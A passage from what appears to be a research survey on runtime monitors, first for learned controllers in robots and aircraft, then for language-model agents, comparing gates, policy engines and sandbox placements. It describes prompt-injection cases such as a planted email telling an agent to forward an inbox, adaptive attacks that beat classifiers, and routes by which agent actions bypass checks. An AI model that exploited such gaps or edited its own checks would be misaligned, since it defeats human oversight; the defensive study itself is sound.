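| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Retraining eventually improved both safety and performance, although more runs timed out during the process. It was also efficient because it concentrated on situations near the edge of the recoverable region. By comparison, three million further updates of ordinary training reduced the number of unrecoverable proposals only from 100 to 78. But even the best retrained network made 8 such proposals, so it still needed the monitor. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, and the network was less reliable among new obstacles.

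A simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, posed a harder problem because its fallback can switch off the pump but cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. The monitor therefore has to predict low blood sugar well before it happens. The researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. However, their definition of a recoverable state covers only low blood sugar, and switching off the pump does not correct high blood sugar.

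Phan and colleagues also found that what a controller learns behind a monitor depends on how its training data record the monitor's interventions. They trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained on data that listed the fallback's safe action in place of each unsafe one proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers trained on data that kept the unsafe action and attached a penalty proposed none. A monitor can therefore keep a machine safe during training and still leave it with a controller that is dangerous without the monitor.

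### Learning on real robots

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao, Sha and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a real four-legged robot. Its goal is "lifetime safety", a guarantee that holds at every stage of learning, whether or not the learning succeeds. The fallback controller computes commands continuously alongside the learned one, so the monitor can switch to a safe command immediately.

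A later system, *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), has a buffer zone inside the boundary of the safe states. The fallback needs time to act, so it takes over when the robot enters this zone. It then updates its physical model of the robot from the latest sensor readings. The safety theorem assumes that the remaining error in this model has a known limit. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot always be guaranteed in places such as disaster areas, so they added a mechanism that estimates the error and tries to compensate for it.

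Mao and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated robot crossing uneven, icy ground. The robot finished the course in 55.5 seconds using the fallback controller alone. Adding the learned controller reduced the time to 45.3 seconds and energy use by 19 per cent. A robot using an earlier runtime assurance method fell, and one using Neural Simplex hit an obstacle. Mao and colleagues attribute the weakness of such methods to fallbacks that rely on an inaccurate physical model. They report only one outcome for each method, so the comparison does not establish failure rates.

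The same system did much worse in a real forest. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) reports 20 trips on a path of stones and packed dirt. The robot lost its balance on seven trips, collided on two and completed ten. The theorem rules out such failures when its assumptions hold, so either an assumption did not hold in the forest or the implementation differed from the design.

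Cai and colleagues' own system, CogRun, had no falls or collisions and completed 19 of 20 trips. On the remaining trip, the robot entered ground it could not cross. CogRun's fallback does not learn. It combines the earlier system's physics-based controller with a route planner, and runs on a separate processor at 200 commands per second, ten times the rate of the learned controller. They also changed the learning method, so the comparison doesn't show which change prevented the falls. Even if every trip had been equally risky, 20 trips without a fall or collision would be consistent with falls or collisions on up to 14 per cent of trips.

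A fallback that takes over too early also reduces performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that a learned controller's freedom depends on how accurately engineers can certify the region from which the fallback can recover. If they can certify only part of that region, the monitor interrupts many harmless actions. Jäger and colleagues therefore keep several verified fallbacks and choose the one that suits the situation. This approach kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes another option, which is to adjust an unsafe command gradually instead of switching controllers. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can cause chattering, where the command changes back and forth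 rapidly.

### Evidence from flight

The most direct evidence that such overrides save lives comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. It pulls a fighter jet up when the jet is about to hit the ground. Under rules from Air Combat Command, a branch of the US Air Force, the system must activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, and then manoeuvre the aircraft clear automatically.

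The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it includes a later case. Jackman (2016) reported in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* that one of the pilots was unconscious when the system pulled his F-16 out of its dive. The system required no information about why the pilot had failed to act, just as the braking rule requires none about why a controller accelerates.

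*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an aircraft into the ground while it is under control accounts for 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents, but that figure describes its capability rather than its record in service. The confirmed rescues do not show how often the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily.

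Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. Agents from two research programmes flew it on 12 flights in December 2022. The aircraft has a safety trip system that can override the agents and remains in place when they change between flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that this system lets the team fly an agent, update it from flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

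Lockheed Martin reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights in less than a year. This figure covers flight-critical software in general, so it does not measure how much the learned agents changed. In tests reported in February 2026, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew missile-evasion agents at more than 100 test points (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*). In another campaign, an agent used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*).

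These tests show that a team can change a learned pilot quickly and keep flying. They provide less evidence about how reliable the safety system is, because a count of flights does not measure how often the system had to intervene or whether it would have caught every dangerous command. Aviation authorities are still working out how to certify learned components. *GURU* (2026) lists recent guidance from European and US regulators and a joint industry standard still in development.

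### What a software agent lacks

The guarantees in vehicles require that engineers know how the machine will respond to a command, that the monitor can measure the relevant state, and that a safe fallback is always available. Often none of these conditions holds for an agent that can access the web and run commands in a shell, the text interface to an operating system.

The effects of an AI agent's actions are harder to predict than a car's motion. A few numbers are enough to predict where a car could be a tenth of a second from now, but a shell command can start any program, and a web request can change a server whose code the monitor can't inspect. An agent's action can also take full effect before the monitor has a chance to intervene. The car in the braking example gets about 2 m closer to the obstacle in one cycle, so the monitor can act while there is still room to stop, but a single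 command can delete a company's only copy of its records.

An AI agent's state is also harder to measure. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can access the complete state, and their rover has 32 distance sensors. To judge an agent's email, a monitor might need to know whether the text contains private data and what the recipient already knows. Cars have a similar problem when a neural network detects the obstacles, because the monitor then relies on an untrusted measurement. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex pattern from control to perception for this reason.

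For software, the usual fallback is to refuse the action. This is often safe, but stopping halfway through a database migration can leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting. Stopping the agent also cannot recall an email it has already sent, just as stopping the artificial pancreas cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

A software gate can usually hold a command for several minutes, whereas a car can't wait for its monitor to finish computing. The gate can also save a copy of the agent's files before a risky command and restore them afterwards. The vehicle approach therefore works well for things that the fixed layer itself controls. The daily cap on transfers meets all three conditions if every transfer goes through the layer, because the layer then calculates and stores the total itself and can safely refuse the next transfer.

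*GURU* applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering work. The agents make proposals, a rules engine checks them, and a validated program, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm, serves as the fallback. Such a fallback is possible because engineers already have trusted methods for some of these tasks, but a general-purpose agent often takes on work for which no validated program exists.

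Preventing harmful actions also doesn't ensure that the agent achieves its purpose. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing vehicle monitors focus on hazards such as collisions and leaving the road. A car can avoid both and still use so much of its budget that it can't complete its journey. The paper adds a check that each high-level command leaves the mission achievable, which requires an explicit description of the route, restricted areas and remaining budget.

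Such a description is harder to write for changes to a company's cloud systems. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to these systems and compares it with the shields on vehicles. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but there is still some probability that an approved change is a mistake.

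## Controlled tests of checks on language-model agents

Researchers usually test a check on a software agent by running the same tasks with and without it. They count how often the agent breaks the policy, how many tasks it completes and how often the check wrongly blocks an action. A test needs all three counts because a check that blocks every action prevents every violation but also stops the agent from doing its tasks. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore also reports the share of safe actions each check allows.

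An agent can complete a task while breaking policy, for example by refunding a customer without checking her identity. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts safe and unsafe successes separately.

Most of the tests below use AgentDojo or the tau-bench family of benchmarks. AgentDojo gives an agent office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the material that the agent's tools return. In the tau-bench family, which includes the newer tau2-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop. It has a written policy to follow, and a language model plays the customer. Both run the agent's tool calls in a simulated environment, and tau-bench scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one.

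Scoring by code matters because language models can be unreliable judges of whether an agent broke the rules. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) had a model judge 2,160 tau2-bench conversations. The model gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 per cent of them but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 per cent. In a sample of 120, two human reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the model had passed all 11. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught all 11 when it had the policy document, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers considered entirely correct.

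### Rules with a trigger and a condition

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. Under one rule, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or prompt the language model to reconsider. In this last case, fixed code determines when to intervene but not what happens next.

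Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that controls a robot in household tasks. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid unless the target is on a list of things allowed to get wet, so it can water a houseplant but cannot pour water on a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out between 15 and 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions in nine of the ten categories, and none in the tenth. With rules, it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent.

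Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so these 2025 results show how well such rules work when the rule writers know the hazards in advance. They also ran a harder test, in which OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the hazardous scenarios. On the remaining robot scenarios, its rules caught about 71 per cent of the hazards, and about 4 per cent of their interventions were mistaken.

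Test results depend on what counts as a risk, as a test on a coding agent shows. Wang and colleagues gave the agent 750 risky requests, 30 of each of 25 kinds. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the hand-written rules flagged 333 of them. Acting as the user, the researchers let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless, which makes about 17 per cent of the flags false alarms by their judgement.

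In two of the 25 categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent had written programs without the requested fault. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 per cent. This is presumably the basis for the paper's statement that AgentSpec prevents over 90 per cent of unsafe executions.

### Limits on tools and arguments

AgentSpec lets an action run unless a rule intervenes, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Each Progent rule specifies a tool and limits its arguments.

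Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, which calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's own account on Slack, a messaging service. The policy comes to allow reading the 20 latest emails and sending Slack messages to that one account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent may try to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so the call fails and the agent can carry on with the summary.

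The policy in this example changes during the task, because nobody could know at the start which Slack account the agent would need. A language model writes the first version and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, then compares the calls that the old and new versions allow. Progent applies an update at once if it only removes permissions, but an update that adds any has to wait for approval. The agent itself stays the same, but updates to its policy pass through a small gate, much like the one Zhang and Zhang propose for changes to an agent's authority.

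Shi and colleagues tested Progent with agents based on GPT-4o. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In both tests, the system automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of updates needed review. Most of the remaining failures on ASB came from attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task required, so the model that wrote the policy had allowed them.

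Those scores come from attacks with fixed wording, which a defence can learn to recognise. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with planted text that changes depending on whether earlier versions worked. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, five of the defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but only Progent also withstood the adaptive ones. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for planted instructions, had blocked every fixed attack but let 28 per cent of the adaptive ones succeed. Progent probably did better because it checks the tool call against rules, and the call must still name a forbidden tool or recipient however the attacker phrases the request.

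Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document, as in the to-do list task. A defence that limits an agent to its intended actions can do little if the user has not specified any. Most of the ten defences either were insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

A low rate of successful attacks can also be due to the model's own resistance rather than the check. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time with no defence and 0.5 per cent of the time with Progent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that removes this resistance. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the call that the attacker wanted, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The test covered 609 combinations of tasks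 and attacks. This design suits self-modifying agents better than the usual one because it does not rely on the model behaving well. However, it tests how the check handles a prescribed harmful call, not how it handles an agent that keeps looking for alternatives after a refusal.

Limits on individual tool calls can miss harmful combinations. ToolGuardian, which also vets new tools, checks calls in the context of a task. For example, an agent may use the network to look up the weather, but not after it has read sensitive local files. Ravindran and Deochake compared three ways of applying the same policy to 20 such scenarios: logical rules, a conventional program with risk scores, and a language model. All three made the right decision every time. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of calls and about whether a tool's effects matched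 its description. In this test, a complete policy mattered more than the kind of software that applied it, though 20 scenarios are too few to rank the methods.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data but cannot call tools. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against the rules before making it.

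A rule might forbid sending the user's files to an address that came from untrusted text. If an attacker hides a new address in a document, the quarantined model may extract it, but the interpreter tracks where the address came from and blocks the message, so neither model has to detect the attack. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable number of tasks.

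*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model has to plan for whatever might appear there, so its plans are much larger than those for AgentDojo tasks, with an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches instead of 4.9 and 3.7. Each plan is fixed in advance, but on average about 24 of its branches depend on an answer from a language model, so untrusted content can still influence which path the agent takes.

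*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's result by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the result before it exists. The researchers therefore had to add a description of the return format to every tool before the system performed tasks reasonably well. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a fixed set of tools. An agent that writes its own tools would need a description for each new one, and an inaccurate description could make later plans fail.

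### Two results from tau2-bench

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether gates help on tau2-bench. In July, Reddy, Challaram and Basu reported in *Reason Less, Verify More* that four gates written in ordinary code substantially raised the number of tasks an agent completed. In November, Im found no significant effect from gates on the same benchmark.

Reddy and colleagues studied the airline tasks, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the policy forbids it. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable booking without an error. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong but no tool reported an error. Their most useful gate reads the reservation from the database and rejects a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make it eligible. Other gates check baggage charges, prevent changes to the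 number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before altering it.

With GPT-4o mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs per condition. A repetition with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26 per cent of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8 per cent. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate had blocked something, as one would expect if the gates caused it.

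In these tasks, blocking a forbidden change served both security and usefulness, because the change would also have made the task fail, and blocking it left the agent a chance to find the right answer. In one task, a customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation. The agent with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without gates succeeded at most once in 16, because the gate checks the database rather than relying on the customer's claims.

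The four gates varied widely in quality. In an audit that pooled several runs, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those calls were part of the correct solution. Across all four gates, 60 of 302 blocks were false. The gate on passenger numbers made no false blocks, yet the success rate rose slightly when the researchers removed it.

Im's gates instead used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to check whether the conversation supported each change to the database before it was made. The model received at most the last 20 messages, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one case, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order, but the order's status began at character 950 of a tool's output, so the checking model never received it. The model rejected the change five times because the status was unconfirmed, and the system ended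 the conversation.

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 airline | 50 airline, 40 retail |
| Agents | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
| What makes the decision | Rules in code that read the database | A language model that reads a shortened conversation |
| After a rejection | The change never runs, and the agent can try something else | In the strictest version, the agent gets two more attempts before the conversation ends; in the others, the change can still go ahead |
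| Main outcome | Completed tasks | Forbidden changes, and whether a change happened when one should have |
| Runs per condition for each model | 250 for both models; a further 750 for GPT-4o mini | 150 airline, 120 retail |

The findings are compatible, because Im never tested gates that apply fixed rules to the database. Im's 2,160 conversations are also split across two models, two kinds of business and four versions of the gates, so each comparison uses far fewer. In the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, forbidden changes in 150 conversations fell from 31 without gates to 24 with the strictest version. That sample is too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

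Both studies suggest that gates have less to prevent in retail tasks. Without gates, Im's agents made a forbidden change in 19.3 per cent of airline conversations but only 0.8 per cent of retail ones. Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. Successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that chance could explain, although a mistake in one gate had blocked some valid corrections.

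Reddy and colleagues' result comes from only one set of 50 tasks, and they wrote the gates from the same policy that the tasks test. Blocked agents also received a message explaining the reason, so part of the gain may have come from the explanation rather than the block. If a gate crashes, their software lets the call through. This avoids additional false blocks in an experiment, but a fixed containment layer would have to block the call.

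Results were less encouraging on the original tau-bench, where Sah and colleagues added a verifier to agents based on two small open models and ran 2,970 conversations. The verifier intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94 per cent of conversations, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, the better model completed the task in at most 21 per cent of cases. The versions with additional checks used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

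This verifier was also a language model. After it rejected three attempts in one turn, the system carried out the last proposal anyway so that the conversation could continue. Fixed code would not need this exception. Dantas and colleagues also note that nobody has replicated the result.

Agents can also recover poorly after a gate made of code refuses an action. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. The gate prevented the forbidden change each time, but it could not make the agent find a permitted solution.

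### A gate that relies on a model's judgement

Ray's closed-loop experiment on AgentDojo tested what happens when no fixed rule is available and a small language model has to estimate the risk of each tool call. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before each tool call, a separate model scored the call's risk, and code blocked the call if the score reached a set threshold. Ray ran 949 episodes with no gate and 949 with each of two gates.

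| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient, with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict, with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the office tasks, it had no successful attacks to prevent, because none succeeded even without a gate. It still blocked 85 per cent of the calls there and reduced the completion rate from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The lenient gate interfered much less with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

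Progent's results on the same benchmark look far better because it reached a similar final attack rate without a comparable loss of completed tasks. Shi and colleagues used a much more capable agent and different attacks, so the comparison is only rough.

A separate test by Ray suggests one reason for the overblocking. A payment can be legitimate if the user asked for it and an attack if the instruction came from a web page, even though the tool call is identical. Ray showed the judges 123 such pairs and noted where each instruction had come from. The 3-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in only 15 pairs and scored the two versions equally in the other 108. A 7-billion-parameter model got 116 pairs right. CaMeL's interpreter records the origin of the data, so it does not depend on a model to make this distinction.

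Ray also repeated 389 episodes, comparing each one with and without a gate. In this comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block changes what the agent does next and can lead it into a different attack. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks without a gate also changed, from 45 to 38, between two runs of the same 389 episodes. The conclusion is still plausible, since a blocked agent has to do something else. Im describes a similar effect in an agent that gave up on a legitimate cancellation and return after three wrongful rejections.

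Because of this kind of feedback, developers cannot predict a gate's results by counting the calls it would have blocked in records of an agent that ran without one. They have to run the agent with the gate in place.

### Tests in which the agent changes

None of the experiments above lets the agent rewrite its own prompts, tools, code or weights. Each run starts with the same agent, so the results cannot show how a gate performs after months of self-modification.

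*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* tests gates for long-lived agents that act on stored information that may no longer be correct. The gates can have the agent verify a memory before acting on it. In one set of results, an agent that always acted on its memory completed 68 per cent of its tasks but had a harm rate of 69 per cent. The agent and its underlying model stayed the same throughout, so the test covers faulty memories but not agents that change how they work. The DoppelVet experiment described earlier used agents that update themselves, but it tested a change gate rather than a check on actions.

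Some evidence exists for one kind of self-change, a switch to another model. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with several models as the agent, while the same model wrote the policies throughout, and Progent reduced successful attacks on every agent. Reddy and colleagues chose their four gates for GPT-4o mini and used them unchanged with GPT-5.2. The stronger model attempted fewer forbidden changes, and a gate intervened in 43 of 250 runs instead of 83. The success rate still rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat this test.

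With GPT-5.2, three tasks in which the gates intervened went worse than they had without gates. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that gates tuned for one model may block too much for another. The gates enforced the same rules on both models, but how much they hurt performance depended on the model, so developers would have to measure false blocks again each time an agent substantially modified itself.

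## How much the checks cover and whether they are correct

In AgentDojo and tau2-bench, an agent can act only by calling a tool, so a gate on tool calls covers everything the agent does. A deployed agent that can run programs has other ways to act, and a gate covers only the actions that pass through it. A well-placed gate can still fail if its code or policy contains a mistake.

### Where a check can sit

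Suppose an agent reads a file of customer records. If the harness sends the request to a tool server over the network, a gateway between them receives the whole request, including the tool's name and the file's path. A check inside the harness can also apply rules based on what the agent did earlier in the session. The operating-system kernel receives only a process's request to open the file. It handles such requests from every program, but has no record of the tool call or task behind them.

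The boundary of a virtual machine is lower still. It confines every program inside the machine, but checks there work on disk blocks and network packets, which reveal even less about an action's purpose. Moving a check away from the model and toward the hardware therefore lets it cover more actions, but with less information about each one.

*Sandboxing and AI*, a blog post by the security engineer akingscote (2026), favors several nested layers, with monitoring throughout, over a single sandbox. It notes that this creates a data-processing problem, because defenders must combine millions of signals from different layers quickly enough to act on them.

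### Counting the routes

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) quantifies this trade-off. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight placements for a check, including no check, and works out from each design which routes the check would always cover.

| Placement | What the check can inspect | Routes always checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|---:|
| No check | Nothing | 0 |
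| Network gateway | Full content of the requests that pass through it | 1 |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | The same | 1 |
| Gateway that also carries local tool traffic, with direct network access blocked | The same | 3 |
| Harness permissions | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | Both of the above | 5 |
| Rules engine inside the harness process | Argument values | 5 |
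| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 |

These counts exclude routes that a placement covers only if engineers have connected the system in a particular way, and actions that a network block stops without checking them against the policy.

Five of the 15 routes bypass every check placed above the kernel. Adding a gateway to harness permissions provides more information about some actions but covers no more routes. Combining harness permissions with a kernel check would cover 14 routes, and whether it also covered the last one would depend on which kernel events the product monitors.

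Most of the systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified have one of the narrower placements. Progent, AgentSpec and CaMeL run inside the harness process, a placement for which the analysis lists five routes. The good test results for these three systems therefore apply to agents that can act only through the routes the systems check.

The number of routes also doesn't measure the share of actions, since an agent may use one route constantly and another never. The list of routes can't be proven complete, because Toyoda and colleagues compiled it from real harnesses, with help from two AI models, and a new kind of harness could add a route.

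### What the products checked in practice

Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions under each placement, without a language model, to compare real products with this analysis. The actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the counts for the other 11 come from the design analysis alone.

Before each run, the test software attempted an action that the policy prohibited, and continued only after the refusal appeared in the log. This confirmed that the checks had started. During the run, a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine. Toyoda and colleagues compared its records with the product's own log, and accepted a logged refusal only if the sensor had found no sign of the action.

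On the routes tested, the gateways and harness checks behaved as the analysis predicted. ActPlane, the only kernel-level product in the test, evaluated 7 of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action, because a kernel-level product checks only the events its developers chose to monitor. A check in the kernel could therefore cover 13 routes, but a particular product may cover far fewer.

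Harness permissions with a gateway did almost the opposite, covering all seven tool calls while the other eight actions took effect without any policy check. Together, the two placements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together. They measured only whether a check evaluated an action, not whether its decision was right.

An agent that modifies itself can change what the checks cover, since a new tool may use an unchecked route. The agent may also be able to edit a check inside the harness. Shah and Kathrotia list four components that self-improving harnesses rewrite, including the code that turns the model's output into actions and the code that verifies finished work. A check in the kernel or at the boundary of a virtual machine is therefore a better choice, provided that the agent has no administrator rights there.

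### A policy engine with proofs

Tether, a research system from Google DeepMind, runs each shell command in a temporary layer over the real file system (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026, *Tether*). It traces the command's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel, while a proxy holds back outgoing network requests. From this trace, Tether infers a sequence of simpler actions of 11 kinds, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". It makes the file changes permanent if the policy allows the actions, and otherwise discards them. The proxy also releases or drops each network request according to the policy.

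Suppose a company's inventory is labeled "sensitive" and a status report is labeled "public". The agent uploads the report, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but changes the report's label to "sensitive". When the agent repeats the upload command, Tether blocks it. A gate that examined only the text of the command would have to treat both uploads alike.

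Like other monitors that track state, Tether updates its record after each allowed action. The record consists of the labels on files and hosts, a label for the information the agent has read, and the agent's privilege level.

The researchers wrote the policy engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved four properties that hold for any policy in Tether's language:

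- Adding a permissive rule cannot cancel an existing rule's refusal.
- No other rule can override a policy that the author has marked as required.
- The order of the rules does not affect the verdict.
- A refused action leaves the state unchanged.

They also proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy they used in their experiments. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, no sequence of allowed actions can bring data labelled "secret" into its context. These proofs cover runs of any finite length and, like the proofs about action gates, don't depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

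### What the proofs assume

The proofs cover the simplified actions, so they apply to a real computer only if Tether has inferred those actions correctly. If Tether failed to detect that a command had copied a file, the copy would keep the wrong label, and the verified policy could allow a forbidden upload.

A program's system calls do not always show how its data moved, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that information passed from the first to the second. This assumption causes some false blocks but reduces the risk of missing a leak.

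Sistla and colleagues tested the inference code by generating sequences of file operations whose correct interpretation they already knew. They ran each sequence in various ways and compared Tether's interpretation with the correct one. They also had an attacking agent try to defeat the system on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as the researchers repaired gaps. These tests make further gaps less likely but cannot rule them out.

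The trusted base also includes the kernel, the tracing software, the temporary file system, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. It is much larger than the verified policy engine. A fault in any of these parts could undermine the guarantee without contradicting any proof.

Tether currently cannot follow data through databases or long-running background processes, although a stricter policy can block those operations. It also cannot detect harmful code in a file that the agent has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in another would require this kind of judgement about content.

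### How well developers test the harness

Few harnesses have any formally verified parts, so their developers rely on testing. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests for ten widely used open-source agents. It focused on the harness code whose behaviour depends on the model's output, because this code determines what effect the output has.

On average, existing tests ran 44 per cent of the lines in this code and 41 per cent of its branches, the alternative paths that follow a decision. When the researchers inserted small artificial faults, the tests detected only about a third of them.

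Test coverage varied widely. Kimi Code's tests ran 93 per cent of the relevant lines, while those of RD-Agent, a research agent, ran 5 per cent. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable imitations of models, servers and tool results, which made unusual situations much easier to test. High coverage is therefore possible even when working with unpredictable models.

Code that applies policy decisions had better test coverage than most. In a sample of 700 decision points, tests covered every outcome at 26 per cent of the points overall and at half of the policy checks (15 of 30). Xiong and colleagues suggest that policy checks are easier to test because a test can supply an "allow" or "deny" verdict directly. Such a test shows that the harness enforces the verdict, but not that the policy produces the right one.

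Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in 100 functions from each of 11 code bases, about one for every nine functions. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 69 of them. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, where the routine that removes secrets from saved records missed some secrets. More bugs probably remain, since the tool detected only 43 of 250 known past bugs even when the researchers told it which code to test.

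Most of these bugs would not let an agent escape containment, but they are a reason not to trust an entire harness. OpenClaw's harness has more than 196,000 lines of code, close to the size of the 1970s operating system that Anderson considered far too large to verify.

### Policies that fail without an error

A gate can also run correctly while applying a different policy from the one its administrators intended. The mismatch is hard to notice because the agent keeps working and nothing reports an error.

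Checks can fail to cover an agent because its software never receives the policy. GitHub, the code-hosting company, lets businesses control its Copilot coding agents through a central settings file. GitHub (2026) warned administrators in July that any client outside this policy "is a gap". GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) reports that in September two Copilot clients began to apply administrators' lists of files that the agent must not use. Until then, an administrator could have wrongly assumed that an existing list applied to every client.

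A policy's effect can also change when nobody edits it. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) describes a gradual rollout in which models that administrators had not configured individually began to follow a company-wide default. During the rollout, two businesses with identical settings could have had different models available. A business that relied on leaving models unconfigured would have had to check how the new default affected them.

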